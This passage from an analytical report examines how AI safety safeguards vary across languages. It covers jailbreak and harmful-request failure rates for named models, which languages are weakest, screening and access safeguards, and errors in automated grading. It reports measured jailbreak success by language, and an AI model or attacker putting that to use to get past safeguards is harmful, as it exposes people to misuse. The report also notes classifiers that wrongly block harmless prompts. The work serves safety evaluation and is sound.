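Casual misusers don't search for gaps. If a share s of misusers switch to the worst language and the rest stay in their own, the overall rate of unsafe answers is

(1 − s) × average + s × worst

For the invented languages, the average failure rate is 2% and the worst is 20%. Suppose a million people each ask once for a scam message. If nobody switches to the worst language, 20,000 of them get one. If 1% switch, the number rises to 21,800. Switchers account for most of the total only when they exceed 9% of all misusers. For harms like petty fraud, harassment or spam, where damage grows with the number of people who succeed, lowering the average would prevent more harm than working only on the worst language.

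A scam message also has to be in a language its victims read. A large operation can translate, but small-time fraudsters probably write in a language they share with their victims, so much of this harm depends on how many people speak each language.

The balance changes if each switcher can do much more harm than a casual misuser. In the example, switchers account for 2,000 of the successes. If each of those did a thousand times as much harm as a casual misuser's success, switchers would cause about 99% of the harm. Biological and chemical weapons fit this case, so a developer needs the maximum across languages for them, even if almost everyone who asks is idly curious.

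### Protection without testing 7,000 languages

Nobody can test safeguards in every language, so a worst-case claim needs another reason to expect them to work in the untested ones.

A developer could translate every request and answer into English and run the safety classifier on the translation. This requires one good classifier and one good translator instead of a separate classifier for each of thousands of languages. It could plausibly cover untested languages too, because a model can help an attacker only if it understands the request. If the translator understands every language at least as well as the model does, it should be able to translate any request the model can act on.

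The argument fails if the developer uses a cheaper model for the screening. Going by Anthropic's figures, Haiku 4.5 would be nearly as good as Opus 4.1 at reading Spanish but far worse at reading Yoruba, so the gap would be widest where the safety training is weakest. A model's fluency can also be a misleading sign of how well it would screen. Burkert and colleagues found that models that translate competently were close to chance at spotting difficult grammatical errors, and they list content moderation outside English among the uses where such precision matters.

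Adding a screen can widen the relative gap between languages. If the screen misses 5% of unsafe answers in A and 30% in C, and its errors are independent of the model's, the rate of unsafe answers that get through falls from 1% to 0.05% in A and from 20% to 6% in C. Both languages are safer, but C's rate is now 120 times A's instead of 20 times.

The screen would also block some harmless questions from speakers of C. A poor translation can make a question about pesticides or medication look sinister, and a developer who sets the classifier to be cautious will block more of these. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem without translation. They paired each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, and found that refusals of the harmless prompts could be up to about twice as common in Korean, which has far more text than most languages.

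A blunter option is to block every language that the developer hasn't tested. The worst case is then limited to a known list of languages, so the developer can measure it. But a list that covered 95% of the world's speakers would still shut out about 400 million people. Blocking only dangerous subjects in those languages would restrict these people less, but the system would have to recognise the subject in an untested language, which was the original problem. A list of languages also doesn't cover everything a model can read. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 encoded the text in some way, and more capable models could read codes that weaker ones couldn't.

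Checks on who can use a model work the same whether a person writes in Yoruba or English. The AI Security Institute calls these access safeguards and distinguishes them from system safeguards, which limit what a person can get from a model once they have access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both kinds. The two models have the same weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has additional classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available directly only to vetted people and organisations. Vetting doesn't protect Fable, so its classifiers have to hold up in every language the model understands. Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers block some harmless uses.

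Bans depend partly on language, because a classifier has to flag the suspicious requests first. If an account loses access after three flags, and the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests in A but 30% in C, an attacker can make about three harmful requests in A before the ban and about ten in C. Identity checks avoid this problem, but they can exclude legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues give the example of login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, which doesn't help a developer with users in Lagos or Dhaka. A student without the right documents, or a researcher at an institution the developer doesn't know, may lose access even if their questions are harmless.

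*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting safeguards separately for each major version of a product, along with how often they block harmless prompts, how easily people can bypass them and how well the model performs after a bypass. Broken down by language, these figures would provide most of the data needed to estimate the compliance and uplift terms, and would show which languages' speakers most often have harmless prompts blocked by a cautious classifier.

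Finally, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, by filtering the training data or by removing the knowledge after training. In principle, this protection depends least on language, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it in any language. But filters have to catch dangerous documents in every language of the training data, and Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works, because so much of the relevant knowledge also has legitimate uses. They describe current methods of removing knowledge after training as fragile. Legitimate users would also lose some answers, but an English-speaking biologist would get no more help than a Zulu-speaking one.

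## Where current models are weakest: tests from 2025 and 2026

Larger tests since 2023 have found some models that are weakest in English and others whose weakest language changes when a jailbreak is added. A developer who tests only a handful of low-resource languages could therefore miss a model's worst case. In 2023, models had seemed safest in English on plain requests and less safe in languages with less training text. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, reported that four models were all much less safe outside English, and GPT-4's results on MultiJail were similar.

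### English as the weakest language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail's 315 requests in all ten languages. Most of the models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran most models at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent each request to each configuration ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

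A 20% failure rate in Bengali can have several causes. The model may refuse unreliably in every language, models in general may handle Bengali badly, or a few requests may have changed in translation. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Here the models are the candidates, and a safe answer counts as correct. The chance that model j answers request i safely in language L is

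P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The first bracket describes the model, with θ as its basic robustness and δ as how much more or less robust it is in language L than in English. The second describes the task, with β as the difficulty of the request, γ as the difficulty of the language for models in general, and τ as any extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor α sets how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

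If α is 1 and a model's robustness exceeds a request's difficulty by 2, the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. In a language with γ = 0.5, this rate falls to 82%, and if the translation also adds τ = 1, it falls to 62%. If the model is also unusually robust in that language, with δ = 1, the rate returns to 82%.

The distinction between γ and δ matters for a worst-case claim. If languages differed only in γ, the same ones would be weak for every model, and researchers could use one list for all developers. Large differences in δ mean that researchers need a separate list for each model. Zhang and colleagues found that δ varied by developer. GPT and Claude models tended to be less robust outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models tended to be more robust.

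In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages.

| Family | Failure rate over all ten languages | Configurations with English worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The configurations aren't independent, because a model behaves much the same at different settings. English was the worst language for 6 of the 16 models. DeepSeek rarely failed in any language, so the reversal has little practical importance for it. The reversal is large for Grok, which had a failure rate of 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that don't reason before answering, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

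English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations, mostly because of Grok, whose 16 configurations alone put English 2.5 percentage points above Bengali in the pooled rate. The result doesn't show that English is now the least safe language for commercial models in general.

A model can seem safer in Javanese because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers where Grok hadn't understood, and it found them in 4.0% of cases in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. With these answers excluded, English was still 6.2 to 9.8 points worse than the three low-resource languages. Counting them all as unsafe would raise the rate of unsafe answers in Javanese to only 19%. The check looked for obvious signs, such as a reply that asks for a translation, so it could have missed cases where Grok half understood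 a request and refused anyway.

Some models appear safer in a language because they understand it poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The success rate of attacks on Aya 101, an open multilingual model, was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the model scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba. For GPT-4o Mini, the success rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

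Another possible explanation for the reversal is that MultiJail's requests were originally written in English and may work best in that language. But that should affect every model, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues also tested 53 of the configurations on part of XSafety. English was again the worst language for 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok ones had dropped off it. A model's worst language can therefore depend on which harmful requests the tester picks.

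Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable faults in 11%. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car, and the models' answers to it counted as unsafe 57% of the time. When a translation loses the criminal meaning, the request can become easier to answer, which makes models look less safe in that language than they are. Such errors explain some extreme cases, but overall translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

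### How much of the old gap is left

Lee and colleagues, who wrote the Korean–English benchmark ROK-FORTRESS, also reran MultiJail on 13 models. They say the models were released in 2025 and 2026, but three of the small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EXAONE 3.5) date from 2024. The table shows the average failure rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese minus the average in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

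| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

By the same calculation, GPT-4's gap in 2023 was 7.2 points. Most of the larger models have closed the gap, but Mistral Large 3, also a large model, has a wider one than GPT-4 had. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point of zero, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this.

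The paper's significance tests are also hard to follow, so the gaps themselves are more useful. The paper marks Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1's gap of 17.4. It also reports that the overall difference (24.5% against 22.2%) could be due to chance, although a simple test on 81,900 answers would make that very unlikely.

A gap near zero means that a model fails about as often in low-resource languages, on average, as in high-resource ones, but it can still fail much more often in one low-resource language. A model that failed on 5% of requests in every high-resource language and on 1%, 1% and 13% in the three low-resource ones would have a gap of zero.

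*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much worse results than Lee and colleagues. The study tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counted only requests that a model had handled safely in English. After translation, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of these requests, depending on the model. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference. MultiJail's three low-resource languages each have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, while a list of 78 almost certainly includes many with far less text.

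The condition matters too. If r_En is the failure rate in English and b is the share of requests that fail in both English and language L, then Migone's "bypass rate" is

(r_L − b) / (1 − r_En)

English can never be the weakest language by this measure, because the calculation leaves out every request on which the model failed in English. Suppose a model fails on 22 of 100 requests in English and 12 in Bengali, with 6 in common. English is clearly the weaker language, but the bypass rate in Bengali is still 6/78, or about 8%. This rate measures how often switching to Bengali works after a refusal in English. It helps estimate the any-language rate, which is 28% for these two languages, but it doesn't show that Bengali is less safe than English.

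Some of the apparent gain may also come from asking a second time. Zhang and colleagues found that answers vary more from one try to the next in low-resource languages than in English. To isolate the effect of language, a tester would have to repeat the English requests too and subtract the gain from doing so.

The condition also makes comparisons between models unstable. Migone estimated the bypass rate in three ways that should all measure the same thing, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them, even though the models' answers were the same. In an invented example, model P fails on 5 of 100 requests in English and on 25 in language L, including those 5. Model Q fails on 30 in English and on 40 in L, including those 30. P is safer in both languages, but its bypass rate is 21% (20/95) and Q's is 14% (10/70), because the calculation excludes the 30 requests that Q failed in English.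 If a tester instead counts only the 70 requests that both models handled safely in English, and all of P's failures are among the other 30, P's rate falls to 0% while Q's stays at 14%.

Migone found that failures were concentrated in certain language families, mostly the same ones for all the models. But the translations for these families also tended to be degraded, so we can't conclude from the study that the models are weak in the languages themselves. The models also differed in which languages they were weak in, and these differences remained under all of Migone's controls. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about δ.

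Bad translations can make a model look safer in a language than it is. When Marx and Dunaiski replaced machine translations with human ones in a conversational jailbreak, its success rate rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. They concluded that poor machine translation, rather than stronger safeguards, had kept the earlier rates down. Testers who rely on machine translation therefore can't assume that its errors overstate the risk.

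Welo Data, which sells language data and so has a commercial interest in such gaps, produced earlier research with nearly the same title as Migone's. A company document, Welo Data (2026), states that low-resource languages can make a harmful response four to five times as likely. It also notes that some models stay fairly consistent across languages, which the headline figure does not reflect.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

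Separating plain requests from jailbreaks resolves some of the disagreement. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages, sending each request plainly and then with each of two published jailbreaks. The table averages their results over the six models for the 200 requests they took from the HarmBench benchmark.

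| Languages | Plain requests | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German, Chinese | 8% | 52% | 62% |
| Turkish, Arabic, Korean | 16% | 51% | 66% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 28% | 37% | 64% |

On plain requests, models are still weakest in low-resource languages, as in 2023. Under the first jailbreak, they are weakest in high-resource languages. Under the second, the three language groups are almost level, although Atil and colleagues describe the reversal as a general effect of jailbreaks. On another 520 requests from the AdvBench benchmark, the first jailbreak again worked better in high-resource languages, while the second worked better in low-resource ones.

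Poor comprehension probably explains part of the reversal. A jailbreak is usually harder to follow than a plain question, and a small model may fail to follow it in a language it handles poorly. Under the first jailbreak, the failure rate of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 11.5% to 80% in English but fell from 17% to 12% in Swahili. Under the second, both Qwen models and the smaller Llama failed more often in the high-resource group, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama still failed much more often in the low-resource group. As models learn to follow complicated instructions in more languages, this accidental protection should shrink.

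The averages hide how much the worst language moves around. The next table gives it for each model, again for the HarmBench requests.

| Model | Plain requests | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bengali, 8% | Arabic, 65% | Bengali, 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | English and Swahili, 6% | Swahili, 29.5% | Swahili, 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Telugu, 47.5% | English, 80% | English, 99% |
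| Qwen2.5 14B | Swahili, 39.5% | Arabic, 63% | English, 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali, 54% | English, 74% | German, 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Telugu, 49.5% | English, 66.5% | Turkish, 92% |

Across HarmBench and AdvBench, every one of the ten languages except Korean was the worst for some model and some type of request. Several were the worst by only a narrow margin, and graders make mistakes, so another run would probably change some of these results. Other differences are too large for another run to reverse. A developer of Qwen2.5 7B who found Telugu to be the worst language on plain requests, and then tried the first jailbreak only in Telugu, would have measured 19% instead of 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4, English was tied for worst on plain requests but was the safest language under the second jailbreak, with no unsafe answers.

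Other tests have also found that the weakest languages vary. With the conversational jailbreak that Marx and Dunaiski used in five languages, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers most often in English (83.6% of the time), while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often in Afrikaans (60.0%). GPT-4o-mini's rate in Zulu was 58.2%, although Zulu had been by far the weakest language when Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with plain translated requests. *Minionese*, an 18-language benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a different pattern of weak languages for each way of writing the request.

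ROK-FORTRESS also fits this pattern. Its jailbreak prompts drew less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The difference was 28 points for Mistral Large 3, although that model had one of the largest gaps in the opposite direction on MultiJail's plain requests. Without the jailbreaks, the difference reversed for the open models, but the five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean than in English, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference.

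Zhang and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that closed models are safer outside English. GPT models, which are closed, were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese on MultiJail, and DeepSeek's open model was weakest in English.

A model's response can depend on the subject of a request as well as its language. Lee and colleagues made versions of 670 of their tasks that replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones. This lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, and when the requests were in English, it lowered the score for all 14 models. A plain translation of an American request keeps the American setting, so it may not show how a model responds to what people in Korea would ask about.

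Even a language that is safer on average can help an attacker. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model answered safely in either English or Korean and harmfully in the other. The harmful answer was in English in about two thirds of the cases, as the averages would suggest, but in Korean in the other 336. Someone who tried both languages would have succeeded in all 1,048, so adding a language that is safer on average still raises the any-language rate.

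### What another language does to the maximum

The worst-language rate can't fall as testers add languages, but it may stay the same through many additions and then jump. The table shows this for GPT-4o under the second jailbreak on HarmBench, with the languages added in an order chosen for illustration.

| Languages tested | Equal-weight average | Worst-language rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German, Chinese | 21.4% | 32.5% |
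| Also Arabic, Turkish, Korean | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Also Swahili, Telugu | 22.4% | 38.5% |
| Also Bengali | 28.4% | 82.0% |

Adding a tenth language more than doubled the worst case, which had been about 40% across the first nine, but changed the average by only six points. A developer might have felt safe reporting the 40% figure because the first nine languages included two low-resource ones.

Anyone who tests n out of N languages without knowing which are weak has an n/N chance of including the worst one. For Migone's 79 languages out of the 7,164 in use, the chance is 1.1%. Even among the roughly 1,500 languages with usable data, it is only about 5%. A developer who can predict where a model is weak will do better, but only if the predictions are right for that model and that type of request.

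Tests in new languages do find high failure rates. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, warns that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45% to 65% of harmful requests in West African languages. None of the four is in MultiJail, and Igala barely appears in any established dataset. If a company added them to its tests, its published worst case could rise several-fold without any change to the model.

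Developers could test only English and low-resource languages, on the assumption that results for all other languages fall between them. This shortcut works fairly well in Atil and colleagues' data. Testing only English, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu would have missed the worst language in 8 of 36 combinations of model, request set and type of request, with a largest error of about 6 points. Testing the low-resource languages without English would have been less accurate. It would have put Qwen2.5 7B's worst rate under the first jailbreak at 50.5% instead of 80%.

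But the good result depends heavily on Bengali, which has many speakers but little text. A developer who took "smallest" to mean fewest speakers would have left it out and measured GPT-4o's worst rate under the second jailbreak as 38.5% instead of 82%. The four languages were also compared with only six others. A model could do as badly in one of the thousands of untested languages as it did in Bengali, and a score that holds up in English and Swahili doesn't rule that out.

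Statistical models can predict some results that testers haven't measured. Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine. When one combination of request and model had produced a safe answer in the left-out language and another had produced an unsafe one, their method identified the unsafe combination about 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can do this because some requests are hard and some models are weak in every language. But results from the other languages can't determine the left-out language's own difficulty, γ, or how a particular model handles it, δ. A developer could use such a method to predict which requests are most likely to fail in Hausa, but would have to test the model in Hausa to learn how often they fail.

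## How reliably the worst language can be identified: a joint government test

A worst-case claim requires failure rates accurate enough to show which language is worst. In early 2025, government AI institutes tested the same two models in ten languages, and their records show how hard such rates are to get. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, with a chapter on each of the nine languages other than English.

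The test used two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The full test had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people fluent in the language graded it too. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

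On average across languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which.

### A minimum and a gap under attack

A developer could present these results as a minimum that every language met. In each language, more than 80% of Model A's answers and more than 60% of Model B's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10–15% of English. The Frontier Model Forum cites the same exercise as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, which is also a fair reading. For example, if 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 80% in another language, unacceptable answers are twice as common in the other language.

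Jailbreaks were the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. According to the Japanese chapter, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Korean reviewers found 127 cases in which a difference in content made an attack succeed in only one language, which was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29.

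The overall score depends heavily on how many jailbreaks the test contains. Jailbreaks make up 36% of the prompts, so the 37-point gap on them in Japanese would by itself lower the overall score by about 13 points. That is roughly the largest gap that Vij and colleagues report between any language and English. Most of that model's overall gap may therefore come from jailbreaks rather than ordinary requests. A test with half as many jailbreaks would have given the same model a higher score in its worst language.

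English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its share of acceptable answers was about 8% below the best language's for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. So even in this one exercise, the weakest language depended on the type of harm.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) warned readers in its February summary not to use the results to judge whether either model was fit for release.

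### Errors in automated grading

At first, the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. According to the Network's summary, people then checked the grades and found errors in those for several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. A developer who relied only on the automated grades might have concluded that no language was much weaker than the rest.

In the full results, the automated and human labels differed by 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The Japanese and Telugu figures are at least as large as the biggest overall gaps between English and another language. It isn't clear which kinds of disagreement these percentages include. The French chapter reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, but 8% disagreement on whether they were refusals in two of the three datasets. The French figure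 may therefore consist mostly of disagreements about refusals, which matter less for safety.

The Japanese chapter gives exact counts for the 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property that came from one benchmark.

| Model | Unacceptable, human graders | Unacceptable, automated grader | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) | 51% |
| Second | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) | 37% |

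The automated grader never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but it missed 40 of the 81 answers they rejected from the first model and 19 of the 30 from the second. Across the exercise, disagreements were most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

Other studies suggest that errors like these vary a lot between languages, which can distort a ranking. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two specialised safety graders with human judgments on 50 MultiJail prompts per language. The better grader agreed with people on 100% of answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The human graders read Korean translations of the answers, which may have added errors. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), GPT-4o caught only about 22% of the unsafe answers in Arabic.

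A grader can also change its verdict when only the language changes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, several of whom had also taken part in the joint exercise, translated English answers into five languages and gave all the versions to six automated graders. On prompts about violence and other obvious harms, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched across languages about 85% of the time, and Llama 3.3's about 97%. Translation errors may explain some of the changes, but a tester using a grader like GPT-4o-mini could find a gap between languages even if the tested model had given the same answer in all of them.

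It is possible to correct for a grader's errors with a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let p be the share of answers that the grader flags as unsafe, s the share of unsafe answers that it catches and c the share of safe answers that it passes. The corrected failure rate is then

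r = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the second model in Japanese, p is 2.75%, s is 37% and c is 100%. These values give a rate of 7.5%, which is also the rate that people found. The two rates have to match here because s comes from the same 400 answers. In practice, a tester would estimate s on a small sample and apply it to a much larger test.

The values of s and c have to come from the same language and model as the rate they correct. With the first model's s of 51%, the second model's rate would be 5.4% instead of 7.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing one correction between two models can reverse which of them looks better, and the same could happen between languages. Suppose the true failure rate is 12% in English and 18% in Japanese, and the grader catches 90% of failures in English but 50% in Japanese. The raw rates are 10.8%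 and 9%, so English looks worse. Correcting both with the English figures gives 12% and 10%, so English still looks worse.

A separate correction for each language takes a lot of human work. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, with a fairly inaccurate grader, it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. Ten languages would take about 2,000 labels, and the intervals could still be about as wide as many of the gaps between languages. Few researchers seem to be doing this work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers from multilingual and low-resource research, criticises their widespread reliance on a single automated grader and a tendency to trust its verdicts too much.

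### Problems with the human grades

The human grades in the joint exercise weren't fully reliable either. Graders in the Japanese test could see which model had written an answer and what the automated grader had decided, so their verdicts weren't independent of the automated ones. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw an answer again. Telugu and Farsi each had only one grader.

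Different graders also seem to have applied different rules. The Cantonese grader accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning and the guidelines appeared to allow such answers. Graders of other languages rejected answers that gave harmful content after a warning. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, so up to a fifth may come from the graders.

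The languages didn't all get the same test. The Canadian team describes translating only 148 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, with no jailbreaks in either, although the total of "over 6,000" prompts that Vij and colleagues report fits nine full translations, which would contain 6,291. Leaving out jailbreaks can make a language look much safer. A model that gave acceptable answers to 50% of jailbreaks and 95% of everything else would score 79% on the full test and 95% without the jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues say they may have left partly translated languages out of the headline figures, but they don't list which ones.

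Incoherent answers cause a similar problem. Many of the Telugu answers the grader marked harmless had nothing to do with the prompt. One model also replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. Such a reply may be safe, but it shows little about what the model would write in Telugu.

Finally, the results come from a single run in each language. The testers repeated some runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin and found the overall rates consistent. Individual verdicts are less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. These random changes partly cancel out in a language's failure rate, but less so in the any-language rate, because a single stray unsafe answer can raise it.

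Even so, the gap between Japanese and English on jailbreaks is far too large to be chance for the first model, and the Korean counts show a gap in the same direction. But the exercise can't establish which language was worst. The overview puts acceptable answers to jailbreaks at roughly 50% for the weakest languages, while the Japanese chapter's attack rate implies 36% for one model in Japanese. Japan ran its own test with a slightly different technical set-up, which might explain the difference.

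### Why the highest measured rate is usually too high

Even with perfect grading, the highest of several measured rates tends to be higher than the true maximum. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten languages, and a tester sends 315 prompts in each, as in MultiJail. Each language will have 15.75 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. By chance alone, the language with the most failures will have about 22 on average, or 7%, and the one with the fewest about 10, or 3%. The worst language would appear to fail more than twice as often as the best, even though their true rates are the same.

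The next table shows the average highest rate for tests of different sizes, if the true rate is 5% in every language.

| Languages | 100 prompts each | 315 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.8% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The bias is especially strong when there are many close competitors, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same problem in common measures of how unequally a model treats different groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, the measures exaggerated the differences more as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

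Averages don't have this bias, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. In the example with ten languages, the equal-weight average has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a single language. The speaker-weighted average is noisier because a few widely spoken languages get most of the weight. Its standard error is about 0.6 points with the speaker numbers for MultiJail's languages.

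These figures assume that chance variation is independent across languages. When testers translate the same prompts into every language, an unusually hard set of prompts raises all the rates together. The average is then less precise than the figures indicate, and the maximum is less biased relative to the other languages.

Chance could explain part of the gap between English and the best-scoring language on privacy. If all ten languages had a true acceptability of 85% on the 148 privacy prompts, the best of the other nine would still score about 4 points above English on average. That is half of the gap for Model A. The larger gap for Model B is harder to explain by chance.

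Overstating the worst rate errs on the side of caution for a tested language, but it can mislead a developer who wants to fix the problem. If a developer retrains the model on the language that scored 7% and retests it, the rate will probably fall to about 5% even if the training had no effect. The developer may also have picked the wrong language. If one language has a true rate of 10% and the other nine have 5%, a test with 315 prompts in each will rank that language worst about 95% of the time. If its true rate is 7%, the test will do so only about half the time.

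A tester can avoid most of the bias by using the first round only to choose the languages that look worst, then measuring those with new prompts. Noise also matters much less when one language is far worse than the rest, as Bengali was for GPT-4o under one jailbreak (82%, compared with at most 40% for any other language).

### What zero failures can prove

The opposite problem arises when a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of getting no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to α, the accepted risk of being wrong, to find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

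r = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5%, this is close to 3/n. For 315 prompts, the limit is 0.95%. In Gaikwad's small test, described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but its true rate on such requests could still have been as high as 3.9%.

The limit for several languages depends on the exact claim. The table assumes that failures are independent and that each of MultiJail's ten languages had no failures in 315 prompts.

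| Claim | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| One language, chosen in advance | 0.95% |
| The worst of the ten languages | 0.95% |
| Ten separate limits that must all be correct | 1.7% each |
| Speaker-weighted average | 0.38% |
| Equal-weight average | 0.10% |

The limit for the worst language is 0.95%, the same as for a single language, because a language with a true failure rate above 0.95% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A developer who publishes a separate limit for every language and wants to be 95% sure that all ten are correct needs the looser limit of 1.7%, because each limit can then have only a 0.5% risk of being wrong. If each had a 5% risk, the chance that at least one was wrong could reach 40%.

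The equal-weight average has a much lower limit because all 3,150 answers count as evidence for it. But if the ten versions of a prompt tend to fail together, the answers provide less independent evidence, and the limit could again be as high as 0.95%.

To show that the failure rate in one language is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a single failure. Showing this for each of ten languages takes about 5,300 prompts per language, or 53,000 in total.

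All these limits assume that the grader catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero observed events. A grader that catches 51% of unsafe answers, as in the Japanese test of the first model, raises the limit for 315 clean results from 0.95% to 1.9%. One that catches 22%, as GPT-4o did in Arabic, raises it to 4.3%.

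## What developers report and propose: system cards and coverage tiers

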